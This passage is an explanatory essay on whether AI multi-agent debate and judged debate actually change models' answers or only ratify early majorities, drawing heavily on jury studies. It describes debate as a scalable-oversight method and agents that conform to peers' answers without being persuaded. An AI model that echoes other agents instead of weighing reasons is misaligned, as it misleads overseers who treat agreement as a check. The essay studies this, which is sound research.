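# Whether AI debate and deliberation change minds or only ratify early verdicts

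## What debate and deliberation protocols are, and what counts as changing a mind

Debate and deliberation protocols are procedures that add a stage of argument between a question and an AI system's final answer. The systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In some protocols, several copies of a model exchange answers and reasons. In others, two models argue against each other in front of a judge, or a single model writes out its reasoning and then reviews it. Developers use these procedures because they expect the argument to improve the conclusion, since a critic may catch mistakes that a single pass misses.

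That expectation can fail even when the transcript looks like deliberation. A group may settle on whatever most of its members answered first, and a model may write reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. Distinguishing these cases from real changes of mind requires some knowledge of how the protocols work and a testable definition of changing one's mind.

### The protocols

An agent here is one running copy of a language model that takes part in a discussion. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential form of multi-agent debate. Each agent first gives an initial answer on its own. The program that runs the debate then pastes the other agents' responses, including their reasons, into each agent's prompt and asks for a new answer. Once every agent has replied, the program can repeat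 this step with the new responses. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. In what Shu (2026) calls the standard recipe in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a majority vote over the agents' last answers decides the final answer.

No agent in this set-up is assigned to oppose the others. The agents are usually copies of one model with the same instructions, and their initial answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The wording of the prompt can also invite agents to change their answers, whether or not the others have given them a good reason to. One of Du and colleagues' versions reads "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response".

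Judged debate has a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to supervise systems whose answers they could not check unaided. Their game runs as follows:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, human in the original proposal, reads the debate and picks a winner.
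5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so the judge favors Alaska again until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Only the judge is meant to be open to persuasion. A debater that drops its line of argument for a new one loses.

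The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an example from arithmetic, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a number so large that the judge could never count them. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on down to a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge otherwise only has to add and subtract. In complexity theory, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and say that whether the central claim holds in any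 particular setting is an empirical matter. Debate does require a judge whose verdict follows the statements, unlike one who decides for Bali at the second step and does not reconsider when the passport comes up.

Self-deliberation involves one model and no other agent. The model may reason in writing before it states an answer, which is often called chain of thought. It may also review its own work: it answers, receives that answer back, and has to criticise and revise it. Du and colleagues call this second form reflection and treat it as an alternative to debate. But self-deliberation also happens within debates, where each agent typically writes out its reasoning before each answer, so any doubt about what written reasoning does applies there too.

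### A two-to-one split that ends unanimous

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, receive a puzzle that Du and colleagues use to illustrate their method. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. A and B calculate 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answer 595. C also finds 140 rubies, but subtracts 35 again after doubling them, gets 245 emeralds, and answers 560. The program then shows each agent the other two responses and prompts it to answer again. A and B repeat 595. C writes that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees that there are 280 emeralds. It changes its answer to 595, so all three agents now agree on the correct total.

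A's working may have persuaded C to switch, because the line that doubles 140 to 280 exposed the stray subtraction. If so, C would have stayed at 560 had it seen a bad argument instead.

But the same transcript could come from conformity, which means moving to an answer because others hold it, whatever their reasons. In that case, C moved because it saw 595 twice. It would have done the same if A and B had sent only the number, or the number with nonsense underneath it, and its remark about the 280 emeralds doesn't explain the move. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, ask whether an agent that gives in to its peers has come to share their view or merely states it.

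A and B may also have had nothing to do with the change. Qian (2026) points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that an answer can change simply because someone asks the model again. A stray subtraction is the sort of slip that a second attempt might not repeat.

Finally, the decision may have come before the text that seems to produce it. In the group, 595 had two of the three votes before any agent had read another's response. If the first majority always wins, the round of debate did not affect the group's answer. C may also have decided before writing. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ask whether a debating agent's answer has already settled once it has read its peers, before it writes any reasoning of its own. If C's had, its written reasoning would elaborate a choice already made, but A's argument could still have persuaded C while C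 was reading it.

The correct result doesn't help to choose between these explanations. If A and B had made the slip and C had started at 595, each explanation would account equally well for C's move to 560.

### Updating, ratification and the conditions that separate them

An early verdict is a conclusion that an agent or group holds or states before the discussion or written reasoning that ought to produce it. Initial answers are early verdicts, so every multi-agent debate starts with some. A discussion ratifies an early verdict if it ends at that verdict and would have done so whatever the arguments were. A group that ends where it began has therefore not ratified its verdict if a good enough argument would have changed its mind.

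Updating is a change that the evidence or arguments in the exchange bring about. It has three conditions:

- The agent's answer changes, or its confidence in that answer does.
- The change would not have happened without the exchange.
- The change depends on what the arguments say.

If C's slip simply didn't recur, the second condition fails. Researchers check for this with a reflection control, where they ask the agent again the same number of times without showing it any peers' responses. If C followed the majority, the third condition fails.

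Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, draw a similar distinction by having an agent answer a question, then answer it again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' bare answers, and after seeing those answers with their reasons. If the agent changes its answer when alone, they record "reconsideration instability". If it keeps its answer when alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing the bare answers, they record "strict conformity". If it keeps its answer in both of those conditions but switches to a peer's answer after seeing the reasons as well, they record "reasoning-only peer adoption".

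Reasoning-only adoption is the nearest of these to updating, but it doesn't match it exactly. It misses cases where an agent reads two wrong solutions and uses them to work out a correct answer nobody had proposed, and cases where an agent's confidence changes but its answer doesn't. It may also count cases where an agent switches because a message with reasons is longer and looks more authoritative than a bare number. Shu warns that a similar comparison, which shows excerpts of peers' reasoning, does not separate persuasion by content from the effect of length or presentation.

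"Changing a mind" here means a change in a model's answers and confidence, which an experimenter can record whether or not the model has beliefs. Qian treats the agreement an agent reports, the agreement its reply expresses and the change in its own answer as separate outcomes, none of which establishes an underlying belief.

### Hard cases

An agent can be right to keep its answer. Suppose A holds 595, and a peer objects that emeralds are rarer than rubies, so there can't be 280 of them. If A repeats 595, it has not updated, but this isn't ratification either, provided a sound objection would have changed A's answer. Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) discusses a similar case between people. After dinner you calculate that each person owes $43, and a friend who is normally as good at arithmetic as you are says $450, which is more than the whole bill. Kelly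 thinks you may more or less dismiss the friend's figure. A debate in which few agents change their answers may therefore be working well, depending on what the agents heard.

A second agent keeps its answer while its confidence in that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If an argument caused the fall, this is updating, although a count of votes would show nothing. Batra and colleagues use a measure that does register it. Where $X$ is the agent's previous answer and $Y$ is a disagreeing peer's, they compute

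$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

from the probabilities the model gives to the two options. If there are only two options, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 raises $m$ from about −2.2 to about −0.4. The margin is still negative, so the agent still answers $X$, but a system that refers every answer below 0.8 to a human would now treat the case differently.

Confidence could also fall simply because a peer disagreed. Philosophers dispute how much such disagreement should change anyone's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on the "equal weight view", two equally competent people who give a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 should both move to 0.5. Kelly objects that this gives the original evidence no weight. He thinks both the evidence and the peer's opinion count, in proportions that vary from case to case. On either view, a loss of confidence that any disagreement would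 have caused, however badly argued, fails the third condition, though it may still be a sensible response.

The definition also excludes an agent that switches to the right answer only because the majority holds it. If C moved to 595 because of two votes, C became more accurate by conforming, and the arguments contributed nothing to the switch. Seeing the votes alone would have had the same effect, and would have moved C to 560 just as readily if A and B had made the mistake. Conforming need not be irrational. Kelly compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper, since they are evidence to the extent that they reliably indicate how things stand. For Kelly, someone who turns out to be a "minority of one" has reason to be less confident, even when that person was right.

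### What depends on the difference

People who use debate to get better answers pay for several agents to write and read long responses. If conformity produces the final answer, they could take a vote on the initial answers and skip the debate. The risk is greater for people who treat agreement as a check, because three agreeing agents may be three pieces of evidence, Batra and colleagues write, "or one decision copied through a communication network".

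Shu points out that when an odd number of voters decide by simple majority, replacing one vote can change the result only if the winning answer had no votes to spare. In the version of the puzzle where A and B answer 560 and C answers 595, replacing A's vote with a calculator's output before the debate changes the result to 595. If C switches to 560 during the debate, the same replacement leaves 560 ahead by two to one. The switch also removes C's dissent, which might have prompted someone to use the calculator.

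*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) places debate within "scalable oversight", the attempt to equip a less capable evaluator, here the debate's judge, to oversee a more capable model. A judge that keeps its first impression whatever the debaters say is no better equipped to do this, even though it has heard both sides.

Juries are the obvious comparison because they are the most studied deliberating groups. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, and Bornstein and Greene, in *Jury Decision Making*, describe juries as a real-world laboratory for questions about reasoning, persuasion and group behaviour. Jury researchers have faced the same question for decades, since the majority on a jury's first ballot usually gets its verdict. After researchers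 recorded several real deliberations in 1955, the outcry led the federal government and most American states to close the jury room to them, and about two thirds of the studies in Devine and colleagues' review used mock juries. By contrast, an experimenter with AI agents can record every word and run the same debate again with one argument changed.

The comparison is weakest on independence. Jurors hear the same trial but bring different memories and experience to it. Copies of one model have the same training, so a fact that one copy never learned is missing from all of them. This undercuts the usual reason for trusting groups. According to *Jury theorems*, the classic results of that name, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, often assume that voters are competent and independent. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78%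 of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time, the same as one voter. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers still vary by chance. Giving them different roles doesn't guarantee independence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) traces the limits of such groups to shared evidence, correlated errors and a fixed rule for combining votes. Mixing models from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that separate models also tend to make the same mistakes, and that this tendency is stronger when they share a developer or a base architecture and when they are individually accurate.

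## Does a jury's first vote decide its verdict?

The best-known argument that deliberation only ratifies an early verdict comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). Most of the book compares the verdicts in 3,576 jury trials with the verdicts that the trial judges said they would have reached. For the argument about deliberation, Kalven and Zeisel used a separate set of interviews. They asked former jurors how their jury had split on its first ballot, reconstructed the vote, and compared it with the verdict. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

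1. The verdict that most jurors favour on the first ballot becomes the jury's verdict about 90% of the time.
2. The first ballot shows what the jurors thought before they deliberated.
3. So the result usually exists before deliberation starts, and deliberation only brings it out.

Kalven and Zeisel likened deliberation to the developer a photographer applies to exposed film: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". They called this a "radical hunch", but later researchers tend to describe it as their conclusion. They also wrote that the minority wins roughly one case in ten, and that these may be "cases of special importance".

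Devine and colleagues say the interviews covered jurors from 225 trials, while *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, mentions only two urban courts and calls the numbers very small. The 90% figure therefore doesn't rest on the 3,576 trials that made *The American Jury* famous. Some groups within the sample were tiny, and only ten juries began evenly split.

### From first votes to verdicts

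The first premise has held up well. Devine and colleagues found the same figure of about 90% across several studies of real juries and many of mock juries. In the largest recent test, researchers at the National Center for State Courts surveyed jurors in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. Waters and Hans (2009) report in *A Jury of One* that the jury convicted 89% of the time when a large majority (for example, at least eight of twelve) first voted to convict, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority first voted to acquit.

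Hans and colleagues give raw counts from the same survey. Of 89 juries with a strong first majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong first majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. The two papers differ slightly, since 11 acquittals among 89 juries mean that at most 88% convicted. But in both, large majorities prevailed about as often as Kalven and Zeisel found.

A single percentage hides how much depends on the size of the majority and the verdict it favours. To describe this, the psychologist James Davis introduced social decision schemes in 1973. A scheme is a table that gives, for every possible first split, the probability of each final verdict. Suppose a jury has $n$ members, each of whom independently favours conviction with probability $p$, and let $d_r$ be the probability that a jury convicts when $r$ members favour conviction at the start. Then

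$$P(\text{conviction}) = \sum_{r=0}^{n} \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r} d_r$$

Researchers can estimate the values of $d_r$ from juries whose first split they know. They can also propose a rule, calculate the verdicts it would produce, and compare those with real ones. When Devine and colleagues wrote, the best-supported rule was "two-thirds majority, otherwise acquit". Under that rule, a six-person jury convicts whenever at least four members favour conviction at the start. If each juror has a 60% chance of favouring conviction, the jury convicts about 54% of the time.

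Devine and colleagues then pooled results from earlier studies, most of them with mock juries, and found that the rule was only roughly right. Their figures for six-person juries were:

| Jurors who favoured conviction at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 of 6 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 of 6 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

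Four jurors who want to acquit get their way far more often than four who want to convict. Diamond (2006), in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, attributes this difference to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which gives jurors who favour acquittal an advantage in a close argument. For twelve-person juries, Devine and colleagues conclude that ten votes to convict will probably lead to a conviction and seven or fewer to an acquittal, while eight or nine make the verdict "basically a toss-up".

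These percentages may not carry over to real trials. Mock juries typically have about 30 minutes to decide, and they hang much more often than real ones. Evenly split real juries have also convicted more often than the table suggests. They did so half the time in Kalven and Zeisel's ten cases, and 71% of the time in 24 cases that Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay studied.

A decision scheme also has no term for what the jurors say to each other, so it can fit the data perfectly whether majorities win by argument, by pressure or by being right.

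### How soon juries vote

The second premise is much weaker. Diamond points out that a first ballot reveals independent opinions only if jurors vote secretly at the very start, which they rarely do. Of the 69 mock juries that Reid Hastie and colleagues studied, 28% voted immediately. The share was 21% in each of two mock-jury studies by Diamond and Jonathan Casper, one about price-fixing and one about the death penalty. Sandys and Dillehay, who telephoned people who had served on real juries, found a share of only 3%.

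"Immediately" is a loose term, since for the twelve-person mock juries it meant within ten minutes. In the National Center survey, about two jurors in ten remembered a vote right at the beginning of deliberation, another four in ten remembered one early on, and the remaining four in ten said it came in the middle or later.

Most first ballots come after some discussion and may already reflect its effects. If three jurors change sides during an hour of argument and the jury then votes nine to three, a researcher who has only the ballot will mistake the result of the discussion for its starting point. This error is probably largest where discussion matters most. Researchers who filmed the juries in fifty Arizona civil trials found that jurors discussed the evidence for longer before voting when the trial had been longer, with a correlation of 0.54. Diamond returned to this criticism in later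 work with Jessica Salerno.

It weakens Kalven and Zeisel's evidence more than their claim. Mock-jury experimenters can ask each juror for a private verdict before anyone speaks, which makes the second premise true by design, and large majorities still usually win. Multi-agent debate is similar, since each agent gives its initial answer before reading the others.

### Why the majority usually wins

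Strong evidence could produce both the first majority and the verdict, so even if both premises were true, it wouldn't follow that the first vote decided anything. If a clear video shows the defendant robbing a shop, ten of twelve jurors may vote to convict at once, and all twelve may do so after three hours of careful discussion. The first vote predicts the verdict, but the jury would have reached the same verdict without an early vote, and it might have acquitted if someone had shown that the video came from a different day.

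There is good evidence for this common cause. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues analysed the first votes of 3,000 jurors and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty when the case against the defendant was stronger. Jurors who didn't believe the police testimony were less likely to do so. Diamond also cites Christy Visher's study of sexual assault trials, in which features of the evidence accounted for 34% of the variation in jurors' preferred verdicts. Characteristics of the victim, the defendant and the jurors together accounted for only another 10%.

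A common cause can't explain everything, because jurors who hear the same trial often disagree. In the National Center survey, 80% of juries that began closely split had moved to one side or the other by their final vote. A six-to-six jury starts with no majority, so whatever settled those cases happened during deliberation. It could have been persuasion, but also fatigue or a few forceful personalities.

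To find out whether majorities win through argument or through pressure to conform, an experimenter has to change what jurors say while keeping the first split the same. Garold Stasser and colleagues came close to this in 1984 with mock juries that had a two-thirds majority. In some of the juries, they had two members of that majority argue for the opposing verdict. Jurors' changes of preference followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the initial split. Devine and colleagues take this as a sign that majorities win through the information they exchange rather than through pressure to conform. A majority usually has more people to think of and voice arguments, so it would tend to win even if jurors were swayed only by reasons.

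This is some of the best evidence against the photographic analogy, but a juror who counts arguments without weighing them will also move towards the side with more of them. To show updating in the full sense, researchers would need to hold the number of arguments fixed and vary their quality.

Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod found signs of both processes in another experiment, in which mock juries decided three charges one after another. The content of the discussion helped predict the verdicts even after the researchers accounted for jurors' initial preferences, and it helped most with the first charge. Devine and colleagues suggest that argument may influence the early votes, while pressure from the majority is the main influence later.

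Deliberation can also change outcomes that a count of guilty and not-guilty votes doesn't capture. In Diamond and Casper's price-fixing case, juries awarded damages that were on average 27% higher than the median figure their members had favoured beforehand. As jurors discussed the harm, they tended to see it as greater. In Hastie and colleagues' mock murder trial, jurors could choose from four verdicts. Juries most often reached the verdict that a group of legal experts favoured, although individual jurors had most often preferred a different one before discussion.

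### When jurors say they made up their minds

Waters and Hans used the National Center survey to follow jurors' opinions through the trial. After their trials ended, 3,497 jurors, 92% of those the researchers approached, filled in questionnaires about when they had started to lean towards one side, whether and at what stages they had changed their minds, and how they had voted.

Only 9% of jurors said they had started to lean during the opening statements, when each side outlines its case before the evidence. Another 53% began to lean while hearing the evidence, and 20% only during deliberation. Most jurors (62%) changed their minds at least once, and 24% did so during deliberation. These answers rely on memory, and jurors may not like to admit that they decided early. But if the answers are even roughly accurate, a large first majority can reliably predict the verdict even while many jurors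 are still changing their minds.

They also conflict with the courtroom folklore that 80% of jurors decide after the opening statements. Polavin (2022), in *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?*, lists versions of this among the "grand claims" that lawyers hear. The number varies by source. The Conversation's *What I teach Harvard Law School students about opening arguments* put it at between 65% and 75% in 2024, and a trial manual quoted in Crump's *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* (2026) gives 30% to 75%.

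The manual credits the claim to Kalven and Zeisel, but Zeisel had already disowned it in 1987, in an article called *A Jury Hoax*. An editor's note to Crump's article quotes him as saying "we never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question". He suspected that lawyers had confused the claim with the finding about first ballots. Steptoe's *Opening Statements in Complex Business Litigation* traces the 80% version to studies from 1959 and 1966 that later commentators took out of context.

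The claim now appears in research on language models. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, prompted 20 models to play jurors and compared their verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. In most models, roughly 70% to 80% of verdicts stayed the same. Wu says this matches "a famous rule" that 80% of jurors decide after opening remarks, citing Kalven and Zeisel as well as Polavin.

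The match would mean little even if the rule were true. Wu's simulated jurors had the evidence in both conditions, which differed only by one additional speech, whereas a human juror who has heard only the opening statements has not yet heard any evidence.

One experiment does produce a figure close to 80%, and it shows why such a figure can mislead. Diamond and her colleagues had mock jurors follow a death penalty hearing and state their preferred verdict at several points. At the end of the hearing, before deliberating, 82% favoured the same verdict as they had after the opening statements. But 30% had changed their verdict at some point after the openings, including 12% who changed back, so the 82% figure doesn't show that the openings had decided the case. Counting changes in confidence, 94% had moved in some way. The prosecutor's opening had also given an accurate and fairly complete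 preview of the evidence, so many jurors would have had good reason to finish with the verdict they started with.

### Verdicts that jurors don't privately share

A majority can also win without convincing the minority. Waters and Hans asked each juror what verdict they would have given if they had decided alone, and compared the answers with the jury's verdict. Between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one juror who privately disagreed with the verdict, depending on how it was measured. The lowest figure uses the overall outcome of the trial, and the highest uses the jury's final vote.

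These figures count juries, not jurors. The paper's abstract says that over a third of jurors would have voted against their jury's decision, but its table lists 351 dissenters among 3,497 jurors, or about 10%. Of the dissenters, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out and hung the jury.

More than 40% of the dissenters who gave in said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors, so they were not all just keeping quiet about a settled view. They were also less certain of their first vote and found the case harder to decide. Some may have partly accepted the majority's arguments. Others may have thought the law required a verdict they considered unjust, which Waters and Hans suggest as one reason jurors give in. The question about which verdict jurors favoured was also ambiguous, and some may have answered with the one they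 favoured before deliberation.

Jurors who privately disagreed with the majority were more likely to hold out if they favored acquittal. Of those who wanted to acquit when the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out to the end, compared with 12.5% of those who wanted to convict when the majority wanted to acquit. Waters and Hans had found no such difference when they compared first ballots with verdicts, so counting votes would not have revealed it.

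Dissenters also tended to sit on juries that voted earlier. Jurors rated when their jury first voted, from 1 (right at the beginning of deliberation) to 6 (only at the end). The average was 2.5 for the holdouts, 2.8 for the dissenters who gave in and 3.1 for everyone else. The difference remained after Waters and Hans allowed for how hard the evidence was to understand, how strongly it favoured one side and whether the ballot was secret.

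An early vote may discourage jurors from raising doubts once they know they are outnumbered. Juries may also vote early because they can already tell they disagree, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The link was modest and in the same direction in all four courts, but it was not statistically significant in any single court.

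## Verdict-driven and evidence-driven deliberation

The timing of the first vote is part of a wider difference in how juries organise their discussions. *Inside the Jury* (1983), by the psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, describes two styles. Saltzburg (1985) quotes their definition in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*. Verdict-driven juries take their first vote early, and their discussion then runs "in an adversarial manner around verdict-favoring factions". Evidence-driven juries "defer voting and start with a relatively united discussion of evidence", and turn to the possible verdicts later.

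An observer can tell the styles apart by three signs:

- when the first vote comes
- whether speakers argue for a side
- whether speakers tie facts to a verdict as they raise them

Suppose a medical examiner finds a dead man's razor folded in his back pocket. In a verdict-driven discussion, a juror who wants a conviction brings up the razor to argue that the defendant didn't act in self-defence. In an evidence-driven discussion, a juror might ask whether someone else could have put it there, before anyone has said what it means for the verdict. Bornstein and Greene add that verdict-driven juries look for the option most acceptable to their members, while evidence-driven juries try to work out what happened and sometimes vote only to formalise a conclusion they have already reached.

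Many juries do some of both. Hastie and colleagues classed 35% of their mock juries as evidence-driven, 38% as mixed, and the rest as verdict-driven.

### The story model

The two styles matter partly because of how individual jurors handle evidence. Earlier theories held that jurors weigh each item of evidence and average the results, or revise a probability of guilt as each item arrives. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Jury*, these theories had limited success in describing what jurors do. Pennington and Hastie instead proposed the story model, in which jurors assemble the testimony into an account of events, with characters, motives and a plot. They then choose the verdict whose legal definition fits that account.

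Jurors who hear the same trial can build different stories, because they fill the gaps from their own experience. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, notes that people often forget or explain away information that doesn't fit their story, and then find it hard to imagine another reading of the events. So a juror who reaches a verdict early usually has a story that makes later arguments against that verdict look weak. Saltzburg reports that verdict-driven juries tend to develop separate individual stories and push for votes on them, while evidence-driven juries tend to work towards a shared one.

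### Sixty-nine juries and one murder trial

Hastie and colleagues formed 69 twelve-person mock juries from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a real trial. The defendant, Frank Johnson, had stabbed Alan Caldwell outside a bar. Caldwell had threatened him with a razor that afternoon, and Johnson returned in the evening with a fishing knife. Johnson testified that Caldwell punched him, drew the razor and ran onto the knife. A police officer testified that he saw Johnson stab downward, and the medical examiner found the razor closed in Caldwell's pocket.

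The jurors could choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and acquittal. Before deliberating, each wrote down their preferred verdict. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, another third needed at least ten votes, and the rest needed at least eight.

| | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors who first favoured first-degree murder | 21% | 28% | 17% |
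| Jurors who first favoured second-degree murder | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| Jurors who first favoured manslaughter | 30% | 29% | 33% |
| Juries that returned first-degree murder | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Juries that returned second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Juries that returned manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Hung juries | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average deliberation, in minutes | 138 | 103 | 75 |

The remaining jurors favoured acquittal or were undecided, and no jury acquitted.

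About a quarter of the jurors began with second-degree murder, yet 39 of the 69 juries returned it. Manslaughter had more supporters at the start under all three rules, but only 20 juries chose it. These results are hard to explain as ratification of a first majority, because most juries can't have had one. If jurors with these preferences sat together at random, only about 6% of juries would begin with seven or more members favoring the same verdict. The familiar finding that first majorities win about 90% of the time is little help in explaining the other 94% of juries.

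Something during deliberation must have moved these juries, but it need not have been argument. Saltzburg suspects compromise. Second-degree murder lies between manslaughter and first-degree murder, and it was the choice of the median juror when those with a preference are ordered from most lenient to most severe. A jury could compromise on it without ratifying a majority's early verdict and without anyone changing their view of what happened outside the bar.

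Saltzburg thinks a unanimity rule encourages such compromises. The table gives this only limited support, since 13 of 23 juries returned second-degree murder under each rule. If compromise under unanimity were the main cause, fewer juries should have returned that verdict when they needed only eight votes. Some jurors may still have compromised to reach those eight votes.

Saltzburg also objects to treating second-degree murder as the correct answer. The real jury returned that verdict and the researchers' experts agreed with it, but Saltzburg thinks the experts and the actors probably knew the real result. He tells a plausible story for each of the four verdicts. In the story for first-degree murder, Johnson knew about the razor, armed himself and went back for a fight. In the story for acquittal, he returned to a bar he had every right to visit, and feared for his life when a man who had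 threatened him hours earlier hit him in the dark. The movement towards second-degree murder therefore can't show that deliberation made the juries more accurate. Every jury also saw the same trial, so a different case might have produced a different pattern.

Juries that didn't need unanimity were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven. They voted sooner, their large factions grew faster, and members of their small factions were less likely to speak. Saltzburg points out that most of these jurors seem to have served before and would have known that unanimity was normal. They may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop once they had enough votes. The researchers could have tested this by telling juries to keep listening to the minority after reaching the threshold, but didn't.

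### What juries do when they postpone the vote

Ellsworth used a shortened version of the same film with 18 twelve-person juries and recorded their first hour of deliberation. Half began with a vote. The other half began with the facts and issues, and four of these did not vote during the hour. Juries that postponed the vote talked more, raised more facts and spent more time on the important issues. Ellsworth's explanation, which follows that of Hastie and colleagues, is that people who have publicly taken a position feel committed to it and spend their time defending it.

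Longer discussion can lead a jury to questions it would miss if it stopped early. Most juries mentioned the razor early and dropped it without working through the implications. When they returned to it, someone would suggest that Caldwell had folded it away by reflex, or that a policeman or passer-by had put it in his pocket. They would eventually reject these ideas and agree that Caldwell had never drawn it. Some juries then ruled out self-defence, while a few went on to ask whether Johnson could have believed the razor was out.

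Ellsworth describes evidence-driven juries moving almost at random from one topic to another. Juries that voted first were slightly better organised, often because they began by asking members with unusual positions to explain themselves. Juries that postponed the vote did not discuss the law more than those that voted first. Across all 18 juries, deliberation corrected factual mistakes but not legal ones. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time.

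Surveys of real jurors give mixed results. In *Deliberation Quality*, Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues (2007) collected reports from jurors and legal professionals in 179 Indiana criminal trials. The juries reportedly did fairly well at reviewing the evidence and understanding their instructions, but less well at hearing from every member, adopting an evidence-driven style and avoiding factions. Juries that reviewed the evidence more thoroughly convicted less often, even after the researchers controlled for the strength of the evidence. But the foreperson's initial preference was also strongly related to the verdict, which gives some support to the view that early positions matter. Gastil, Burkhalter and Black (2007) were more favourable, concluding from the accounts of 267 municipal jurors that juries showed a high level of competence. However, jurors may be generous when they describe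 their own deliberations.

None of this establishes that postponing the vote improves deliberation. In real courts, juries may vote at once when a case is easy and review the evidence at length when it is hard. The film experiments avoid that problem because every jury saw the same case, but Ellsworth's juries still chose when to vote. A jury whose members mostly agreed, or one with several impatient members, may have been more likely to vote early and would have had less to say anyway. With nine juries in each group, Ellsworth treats the results as a close case study and mostly avoids statistical tests.

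To tell whether a deliberation style causes an outcome or only accompanies it, an experimenter has to assign the style. In their 2001 review, Devine and colleagues describe one such experiment, by Tatsuya Kameda, which used a civil case with two legal criteria. Some mock jurors made individual judgements before the group discussion, a procedure the reviewers treat as verdict-driven. Other juries considered the criteria as a group, one at a time. Starting with individual judgements led to more findings of liability when the law required both criteria, and to fewer when either was enough. Procedure can therefore change verdicts, but this experiment doesn't show which procedure produced better ones. Devine and colleagues recommend that judges tell juries not to vote before they have fully discussed the evidence, and they list deliberation style among the topics that need more research.

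### The style built into AI debate

Standard multi-agent debate, as *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes it, is verdict-driven by design because the agents give initial answers, which amount to a first vote, before any discussion.

Initial answers would matter less if they stayed private. Hastie and colleagues' jurors also recorded a verdict before deliberating, but about a third of their juries still had an evidence-driven discussion because nobody had to open with those verdicts. In multi-agent debate, the program circulates the initial answers, and agents receive each fact from the others as a reason for one of those answers. The agents don't have to defend a side, so their debate can be less adversarial than a factional jury's deliberation. Judged debate shows all three signs of the verdict-driven style because each debater has an answer to defend from the start.

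Some evidence suggests that early positions constrain AI groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 2,677 recorded discussions with flawed group decisions. In 571 of them, an early answer, estimate or dominant advocate set the group's direction, and later rounds failed to change it. These counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often an early answer survived because it was right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a similar pattern in selected transcripts of simulated advisers. The agents announced their attitudes to risk in their first messages, and the discussion mostly strengthened their initial leanings.

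Facts can also disappear as a debate goes on. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussing ethical cases had all the critical facts before the debate. They retained 79% of them after one round and only 47% after three. The average agent's share fell from 96% to 18%. Ellsworth's juries, by contrast, returned to important facts repeatedly. The agents may have lost facts because they shortened their replies rather than because they answered early. Comparing this debate with one in which the same agents discuss the facts before answering would settle the question.

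A discussion that begins with a vote can leave someone who relies on it worse off than no discussion would. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents received some shared facts and some private ones, voted, exchanged two rounds of messages and voted again. The same model then answered the question in a separate step, and it was less accurate with the complete transcript than with no notes. Imel and colleagues conclude that the evidence was lost during the discussion, but this result doesn't show that the early votes caused the loss.

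### Protocols that put the evidence first

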